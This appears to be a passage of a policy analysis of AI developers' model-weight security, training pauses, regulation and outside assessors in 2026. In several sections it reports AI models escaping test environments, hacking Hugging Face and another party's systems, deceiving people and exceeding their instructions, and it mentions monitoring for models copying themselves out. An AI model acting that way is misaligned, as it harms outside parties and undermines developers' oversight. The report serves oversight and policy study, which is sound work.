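| Company | When its 2025 framework calls for a stop | Could weak weight security cause one? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Development stops if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Not by itself; theft protection is one of the measures that accompany the stop |
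| Microsoft | Development and deployment pause if Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce | Yes, in principle, because weight security is one of the required protections |
| Amazon | Release waits if a model passes a critical threshold and the safeguards are inadequate | Possibly for a release, but there is no similar promise about training |
| xAI | xAI may shut down a running system in an emergency | No; it aims to stop motivated thieves other than states, but does not promise to stop training if it cannot |

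Microsoft's rule comes closest to making security a condition for training, although Microsoft judges for itself whether it has reduced a risk enough. Meta's rule also covers training but is the hardest to trigger. It applies only if a model makes possible a catastrophe that nobody could otherwise cause. If a model made a catastrophe much easier to cause, Meta would only have to keep it unreleased.

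Of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, Johnson names only Meta among the developers whose models got out of internal test environments that summer, and does not say what Meta's models did or how the company responded. Axios wrote in August that "every major AI lab" had reported a recent cyber incident, but its examples came only from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither report establishes whether Microsoft, Amazon or xAI had an incident.

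No pause at any of the four is publicly established. On September 2, Nolan called Anthropic the second of the leading AI labs to reveal a pause in advanced training, after OpenAI. This is good evidence that Meta had not announced one by then, but weaker evidence about Microsoft and Amazon, which Nolan may not have counted as leading labs. It is no evidence either way about undisclosed pauses. Anthropic had stopped some of its RL for weeks before it told anyone, and another company could have done the same.

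### Chinese developers

None of the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list of published safety policies was Chinese. The Beijing company Zhipu had signed the broader Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. They also agreed to invest in protecting unreleased and proprietary model weights. The commitments are voluntary and set no minimum standard for that protection.

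The leading Chinese companies kept launching models that summer. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on August 14, the day Anthropic published its Risk Report, according to 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. Moonshot had recently released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and DeepSeek had launched the official version of V4 Pro. The article mentions no pauses or incidents at these companies. The launches are weak evidence about whether training continued, since a company can release a finished model while pausing training on the next one. It remains unclear whether any Chinese developer paused training or had a similar incident.

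### When a developer publishes its weights

Many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years. Limiting outgoing data is pointless when anyone can download the weights. Requiring such a model to be safe from theft would in effect ban its publication.

Theft still matters before a model's weights are published. The company may want to finish its safety tests first, and may decide not to publish if they go badly. Someone who steals the weights early can take away that choice. The company may also keep its strongest models private, and those need the same protection as any other developer's, as does the know-how behind the models it publishes.

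Containment during training and testing is just as important for open-weight models as for closed ones. A model can reach the wrong computer during RL whether or not its developer plans to release the weights, so the failures that led Anthropic and OpenAI to pause could happen to any developer that trains models to use tools.

Once an open-weight developer publishes a model, it can no longer do what Anthropic did in August, when it added a classifier and stopped certain uses of models that ran on its own systems or through its own service. It therefore has to deal before publication even with problems that a company like Anthropic could still fix after launch.

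## Has any developer stopped because its weights could be stolen, and if not, why?

In the only known case, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next frontier model in autumn 2026, largely to improve the protection of its model weights. The best explanation for the lack of other cases is that, until then, no developer had publicly set itself a security requirement that it could not meet in time. Competition, cost and the difficulty of noticing a theft probably also played a part.

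### The autumn delay

The public first learned of the delay from Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported on October 26 that the company had put off training a new model by more than a month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) said the purpose was to strengthen safeguards against the theft of weights. Five weeks after the October 26 report, Amodei wrote about a delay and gave two main purposes for it, weight security and alignment.

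Anthropic was probably describing the same delay both times, since the stage of training and the approximate length match. However, Amodei described a delay from November to January, and the company had told investors about one before November. Either Anthropic told investors about a delay it had decided on but not yet started, or it delayed pretraining twice. It does not appear to have said which.

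The prospectus is better evidence than the essay, because investors can sue in the US over materially false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic also had little reason to exaggerate there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, thought the company was trying to sound normal to investors and playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

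Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that included alignment work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). This is evidence against some readers' suspicion that the company was relabeling a natural gap between training runs, because a company doing only that would not need to take people away from the teams that improve its models.

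Anthropic has not said what level of security would end the delay. At best, outsiders will be able to see when pretraining starts, but they won't be able to tell whether the weights are secure enough by then.

Two earlier decisions came close to being halts over weight theft, but neither qualifies. Anthropic's spring security effort was partly about theft, but the company announced no halt. OpenAI tightened its weight protection while some work on Astra was paused, but never gave theft as the reason for the pause.

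### Requirements that were already within reach

Amodei's reason for the delay helps explain why there had been no earlier ones. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, he wrote that Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached at the time. Once a company commits to a requirement above its current security, it has to wait, lower the requirement or proceed without meeting it.

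Developers have mostly avoided commitments that would require them to stop because their weights could be stolen. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirement shortly before launching Claude Opus 4, and later turned its target for defense against states into a recommendation for the industry. OpenAI does not specify which attackers its security should stop, and Google DeepMind can accept a lower security level than the one it recommends.

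The same record can also be read more favorably. ASL-3 was a demanding standard for Anthropic, which built more than 100 new controls to meet it. A company that starts early enough can meet a difficult requirement without delaying anything, which is how a safety framework is supposed to work. Outsiders have trouble telling a developer that prepared well from one that set an easy requirement, and Anthropic seems to have done some of both with Opus 4.

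Developers also decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and they can avoid stopping by concluding that it falls just short. METR, for example, thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the threshold for AI research months before the company said they had.

Companies decide for themselves when a model needs stronger protections, but they have often made this decision against their own commercial interests. Anthropic with Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent both applied stronger protections before they were sure the models needed them. Neither company then announced a stop because its weights could be stolen, probably because the security requirement was vague or the company believed it had already met it. Companies' control over the security requirement therefore seems to have mattered more than their control over when it applied.

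### Defense against states could take years

A developer that promised to wait until its weights were safe from the most capable states might have to wait for years. In 2024 RAND did not think that level of security, which it calls SL5, was possible yet. RAND also warned that if AI systems became more capable quickly, adequate security would require large investments "starting today". Companies that did not begin then have more work left now, and will wait longer if they insist on finishing it before they train.

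Part of the work is also outside a developer's control. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of an advanced fighter aircraft whose plans China stole. Many companies worked on the aircraft, and the thieves broke into some of the less secure ones and through them reached others. The government had a strong incentive to protect the design and still failed. AI developers have a similar problem because they run their models in data centers that belong to other companies.

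This is a good reason not to promise to wait for SL5, but it doesn't explain why developers didn't wait for something smaller. A company could postpone training until it had finished one particular control, such as a lower limit on outgoing data. It could also postpone training for a fixed number of weeks, which is roughly what Anthropic did in autumn 2026, with an option to extend.

Six weeks is unlikely to be enough to protect the weights against states. The disputed reviews of December 2026 put Anthropic at or just below SL3, and some of the measures RAND adds at SL4 involve new hardware or changes to data centers. The delay might still make theft harder for criminals and dishonest employees and give the company time to start on the slower work.

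### A theft can go unnoticed

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, with its own staff and records, that could complain. The break-in became international news while OpenAI was still investigating (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Someone who copies model weights may leave no comparable witnesses or records, because the developer still has its weights and its service still works. Developers are therefore more likely to face pressure to pause after a model escapes than after its weights are stolen.

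The difference is smaller than it looks. Anthropic found its models' break-ins in its own records, not through complaints from victims, and OpenAI's September stop followed an alarm from its own monitoring. A developer with good monitoring might also find evidence of a theft. No incident prompted Anthropic's autumn delay.

Known thefts of weights are rare. Besides the 2023 and 2024 leaks that RAND counted, a news search found one intrusion involving weights, at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other businesses. There may well be others.

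Fireworks discovered on October 6, 2026 that someone was using its internal credentials without permission, and it began telling customers the next day. At that point it had detected no access to customers' models or datasets. On October 23, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted some of the company's research machines. A day later they used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

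Fireworks told customers about the second breach on November 9 (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026), 16 days after the intruders had reached the development machines. By then, Fireworks had confirmed that the intruders had accessed some customers' datasets, login secrets and incomplete model weights, according to Yam News' *警惕AI資安風險* (2026). Greig mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights specifically.

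The incident is modest evidence that companies can be slow to learn what intruders have reached. The first notice may have been correct when Fireworks sent it, since the intruders may not have reached any weights until the second breach. There is no report that the weights belonged to a leading developer's model, and an incomplete set may be of little use. The intruders may not have been looking for weights, since Yam News connects the attack with a trade in stolen access to language models, which can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day in computing charges. But they got in through a supplier, as in the fighter aircraft case, and that route could also lead to more valuable weights.

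### What a delay gives to rivals

Anthropic has long argued that a company that pauses alone mostly hands the lead to others, and it repeated this in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei has since written that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race, and it would be almost half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival.

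That comparison assumes that a six-week delay in pretraining sets the company back by six weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime. He thinks his model slightly underestimates this effect.

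Lifland meant this as a criticism, since he wants AI progress to slow down much more. For weight security, though, a small effect on progress is an advantage. The delay means the company doesn't create a new set of valuable weights while it improves its defenses, and he estimates that it barely sets back the developer's capabilities. If he is even roughly right, competition is a poor reason for not having done this before. But his estimate does not cover lost sales, and Anthropic could still lose customers by releasing a model later.

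Less pressure from competitors may also have made it easier to wait in autumn 2026. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, suggested that OpenAI had recently lost about as much time to its own safety problems. He also thought Chinese companies were starting to fall behind because US developers had made it harder to train imitations on their models' answers. This is one reader's interpretation, but it fits the timing. He added that rivals who can no longer imitate a model have more reason to steal it.

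### Delays that nobody announces

There may have been more delays over theft than the one known case, since a company might move a start date by a few weeks without telling anyone outside. Security teams usually work while other teams train, and Anthropic told investors that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. If pretraining takes three months, a company has that long to finish its protections before the model is complete, although the partly trained copies become more valuable along the way.

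Anthropic's record gives some reason to suspect that a security delay could go unreported. It did not disclose its spring security effort or its summer training pause until both were largely over. A developer also has a legitimate reason to keep quiet, because announcing that its weights need better protection might encourage thieves to try before the improvements are finished.

This explains OpenAI's silence less convincingly. In 2026 OpenAI published embarrassing accounts of models escaping, deceiving people and exceeding their instructions, and explained which work it had stopped as a result. If fear of theft had been an important reason for those pauses, the company would have lost little by saying so, at least after the work resumed.

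### Would it be worth waiting?

A developer might also go ahead because it thinks the wait would cost more than it is worth. The example below shows how that calculation works. All the inputs are assumptions:

- Waiting two months lowers the chance that someone steals the model from 10% to 5%.
- A successful thief gains a three-month lead over openly available models. After that, anyone can download a model just as good, and the stolen copy adds no further harm.
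- Waiting costs the developer $0.7 billion.

The wait lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points, so it is worth its $0.7 billion cost if a theft would do more than $14 billion of harm ($0.7 billion divided by 0.05). If the thief's lead is three months, that threshold is about $4.7 billion of harm a month. If the lead is 6.5 months, near the lower end of Amodei's 6 to 12 months, the threshold is only about $2.2 billion a month.

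The table shows the harm per month above which waiting pays, still assuming that it costs $0.7 billion.

| Assumed effect of waiting on the chance of theft | 3-month lead | 6.5-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 9% | $23.3 billion | $10.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| From 10% to 5% | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| From 50% to 25% | $0.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.2 billion |

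The result of a delay depends most on how much safer the weights become during it, and no developer has published an estimate of that. If the security team needs a year to improve security substantially, a two-month delay may achieve little.

A harm of $4.7 billion a month is large for ordinary crime but small compared with the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. OpenAI's framework covers harms of hundreds of billions of dollars. Waiting would be worthwhile if a stolen model added a 1.6% chance each month of a $300 billion disaster. With a 6.5-month lead, an added 0.7% chance a month would be enough.

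The calculation leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Customers have to wait for whatever good the new model would do, which strengthens the case against waiting. But openly available models improve during those two months. If the developer then trains the model it had planned, a thief gains a lead over them of one month instead of three, and the harm needed to justify waiting falls from $4.7 billion to $2.8 billion a month. A developer that spends the time designing a better model may lose that benefit.

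Anthropic could afford a cost like this. It had $33.2 billion in revenue over nine months, or about $3.7 billion a month, according to prospectus figures reported by EconoTimes. The assumed $0.7 billion is about a tenth of two months' revenue, and about half a percent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company had on hand in October, before its listing raised more.

A developer might still decide not to wait, because waiting can be against its own interests even when it would be better for society as a whole. The developer bears the cost of waiting, while other people bear most of the harm from a theft. If Anthropic considered only its own finances, the wait would be worthwhile only if a theft would cost the company more than $14 billion, almost four months of revenue. A theft might lose it some customers and damage its reputation, but the victims of a cyberattack or a biological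 weapon would mostly be people with no connection to the company.

### Should developers train models they cannot secure?

Amodei now wants governments to require something like what Anthropic promised until February 2026. A law would also bind Anthropic's American rivals, which the promise did not. Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Companies would also have to assess the risks, including security risks, each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally.

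The case for requiring adequate security before training is that a theft cannot be undone. Security takes time to build, so a developer that starts on it only after training leaves its most valuable model poorly protected in the meantime. Such a rule would close that gap for the new model but would not protect the models a company already has.

In June 2026, OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a reasonable position on who should have the final say, but it does not justify a company training a model it cannot protect while it waits for governments to act.

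Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous training, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work. But he thinks thresholds are the wrong main tool for slowing AI down and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Given the current state of risk assessment, he expects disputes whenever a government has to decide whether a model is safe enough.

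Weight security has the same problem, as the dispute over the December reviews showed. Computing power should be easier to count, but capping it would not make weights harder to steal, so a cap could only supplement a security rule.

Lifland also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume only if the negotiations failed, and then as slowly as the US could without losing to China. That plan also depends on weight security, because a country that can steal the leading model can keep up without developing its own.

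Mowshowitz is skeptical for a broader reason. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Amodei has to believe that excellent operations and moderate caution can make AI acceptably safe. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. Amodei's view is probably most defensible when applied to protecting weights, because companies know many of the measures that make theft harder and can put them in place with careful work, whereas nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent system reliably safe.

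The main argument for going ahead is that someone less careful will otherwise build advanced AI first. RogerDearnaley gave an illustration in which AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly but only 60% if a rival does, so Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. Amodei makes a similar argument about authoritarian states.

The risk of theft weakens both arguments, as it weakened Anthropic's case for dropping its promise to pause. If an authoritarian state can copy the weights, the 80% estimate is too high, because it applies only if Anthropic alone has the model. How much too high depends on how likely a theft is and how far behind the thief was beforehand, and those two factors also determine whether a delay is worthwhile.

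## Who can check a developer's security, and who can make it wait?

No outside body publicly certifies how well OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind protects its model weights. Under European rules, a developer is supposed to choose a security target and meet it, while American state laws mainly require developers to publish their plans. Governments can make a company wait. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline for almost three weeks, but the order was prompted by concern about misuse and did not make the weights harder to steal.

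### What outsiders can see

The public learns about weight security mostly from documents that the developers write themselves.

| Document | What it can reveal | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The attackers a company aims to stop, if it names them | Whether the protections work |
| System card | The kinds of controls around one model | Numbers, exceptions and test results |
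| Risk report | Gaps the company admits | The size of the gaps, and changes since the report's cutoff date |
| Incident notice | A defense that failed, and sometimes the reason | Thefts that nobody noticed |

Incident notices are the most convincing of these, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. But the notices of summer 2026 were about containment. In August, for example, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked another party's system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. That disclosure doesn't show how hard it would be to steal Meta's weights.

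Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A thief who knew the exact rate of outgoing data that sets off an alarm could stay just below it, and an intruder could use a list of unfixed exceptions to decide where to start. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a commercial reason, since details about computing power and training could help competitors.

Cryptographers have an old rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security for model weights can't fully meet this standard because it depends on thousands of settings and people, and some of them will be wrong at any given time. The rule still suggests that companies could publish more than they do. A developer could name the attackers it defends against, give the number of people who can reach the weights, and report whether an outside team recently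 tried and failed to steal them. The access number alone would have settled much of the argument about Anthropic's insiders, in which estimates ranged from 50 people to 3,000.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 lets companies show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

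A company that signs the security chapter must state which attackers its protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and then meet that goal. The code lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, keeping a register of every device that holds them, and getting independent security reviews, but a company may use alternatives that achieve the same purpose. The duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one anybody can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

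Europe requires AI developers to meet a security level but largely lets them choose it. This is still more than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers, because the framework names no attackers.

The code also comes closest to requiring developers to stop. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and those risks include theft. A company could therefore have to wait if it judged its own security too weak. Since August 2026 the EU has also had the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. A market restriction would delay a European launch but could not directly halt a training run in California. The EU does not appear to have used these powers to address weight security.

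California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law sets no minimum level of protection, but it requires companies to follow their own frameworks and to publish any significant change, with a justification, within 30 days. A promise to pause that is written into a framework would therefore be enforceable, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

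This gives companies a reason to promise less, because any developer that now writes a firm promise takes on a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer promise avoids. Less than eight weeks after the California law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law influenced the decision.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later agreed to drop that ban, the part that could have forced a company to wait.

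Illinois has gone further on checking. Its law also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). An auditor with access to internal systems could find out whether a company has the controls it describes, but will have less to check if the company has described them vaguely.

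| Rules | Do they require a security level? | Can they force a stop? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes, but signatories largely choose it | Yes, through limits on the European market |
| California SB 53 | No, only disclosure and compliance with the company's own framework | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No, mainly disclosure | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, disclosure plus independent audits | No |

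The rules also differ on whether a developer must report a theft. Under the EU code, a company has five days to tell the authorities about a serious security breach, including the loss of a model's weights. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy agency could copy a frontier model and use it secretly for years without the developer having to report the theft.

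### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not block only foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

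The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might end up with foreign military intelligence services. The law firm considered both uses novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that using cloud software remotely did not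 count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

The government did not publish the order or its evidence. According to press reports that Mayer Brown cites, a US company had told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives a much milder account. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

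Outsiders could not tell which account was more accurate. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked for the technical evidence in a letter from the office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether the department had first tried to get Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

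On June 26 the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5. It withdrew the order completely on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Fable 5 returned a day later. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong foreign users.

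Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions.

The government's suspension lasted about as long as some of the companies' voluntary pauses that year, but it cut off customers' access to products and did not order a halt to training. In their own pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stopped training and testing while their products stayed on sale.

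Anthropic's complaint about the process was reasonable. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases under a law with clear and fair procedures, and a secret letter with no published test for compliance was a poor substitute. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's own restarts had a similar weakness, because the companies also decided privately when their safeguards were good enough.

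The order did little for weight security, because the weights stayed on the servers. The government already had a more relevant rule from January 2025 that extended export controls to model weights themselves, but the Trump administration had chosen not to enforce it.

### Review before release in the United States

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary review. Developers may offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Axios reported that the details were still not public in August.

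OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 showed how voluntary review could work. The company previewed the models to the government, which asked it to release them first to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed on June 26, shared the partners' names with officials, and called the arrangement a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI could in theory have refused, but the government had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier.

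On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

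Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models. That would help if a model escaped, but not if someone stole it.

As of early December, the federal government still had no general power to review models before release. A voluntary review 30 days before launch comes late for protecting a model's weights, because they already exist by then.

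### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. In September, Amodei promised to give a team ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the idea to the supervisors regulators place in banks. Six people from METR started work at Anthropic in October.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. METR can disclose that it had to remove material and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

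OpenAI followed in November with four assessors, each assigned a subject. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor and host | Subject | Particular terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | So far, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Employee-like access; no veto |
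| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest RL run, then a planned test of its monitoring | Chooses its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results on internal-only models |
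| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

None of the OpenAI assignments covers theft of the weights. METR's planned test of OpenAI's monitoring comes closest, since a good monitor might catch a model trying to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems. Amodei wanted assessors at Anthropic to check "adherence to safety practices and commitments", which could include weight security, but METR's first assessment there covered the pace of research. Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into.

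RAND reportedly assessed the security of Anthropic's model weights without access to the company's internal systems, which Anthropic complained about in December. The assessors who do have access are mostly studying something other than weight security.

The first published results also suggest how much outsiders would learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up its competitors. A similar arrangement could work well for weight security, because the public mainly needs a conclusion it can trust, and the evidence would help thieves.

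Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another safeguard, in which a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report.

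Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. That last point makes METR unlike a bank regulator, which a bank cannot dismiss. METR cannot make Anthropic delay training or a launch, though it can embarrass the company by publishing a bad result or disclosing that it has lost access.

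In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was pleased with OpenAI's choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's September promise of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Thieves can also try to reach a developer's secrets through its assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that in May they searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. This risk is a good reason for assessors to work on the developer's premises, using its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic and Transluce will at OpenAI.

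### The Pacing the Frontier letter

An assessor could also check whether several companies were keeping an agreement to slow down. Interest in such agreements grew after July 28, 2026, when 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first signatories included Amodei and his cofounders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

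The letter's signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated, as quoted by The Next Web. Reece (2026) quotes a passage about buying time to "develop security measures", among other purposes. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this made the letter stronger, because people who disagree about when to slow down can still agree to prepare for it.

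Some signatories had doubts even about that, according to personal comments quoted in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, hoped the government's tools would not become excessive.

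In September, five state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on developers to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves, with third parties to verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

### How could developers slow down together?

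*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and informs the other developers, which also pause related work. They study the danger, add protections and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between companies, a shared auditor or a law.

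The agreement would address Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, since rivals would stop too. But it would take effect when a model has a dangerous ability, not when a company has weak security. To cover the theft of model weights, it would also need a condition such as "nobody trains a model above this level until an auditor confirms that its weights are safe from organized criminals".

Most kinds of safety are hard to verify. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This objection is weaker for the security of model weights, where an auditor can inspect access records, count exceptions and hire a team to attempt a theft. But a foreign intelligence service might still succeed where that team failed.

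Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. US law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that agree to delay their products are agreeing to limit what they sell. A safety motive might not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its members had to avoid competitive bidding to protect the public. Alaga and Schuett considered antitrust one of the main legal problems with their plan. A law requiring every developer to wait would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal. A shared security standard would probably also be easier to defend than a shared launch date, since each company could go ahead as soon as it met the standard.

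The other large objection concerns China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories did not think any company could risk slowing down alone, and a purely American agreement would create the same problem between countries. An international agreement would be harder to verify, because Chinese companies might not admit foreign inspectors. The inspectors might then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the number of chips in a data center and the electricity it uses.

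Those measurements could reveal a secret training run but not the theft of a model. A country could keep its promise to train nothing new and still copy an American model.
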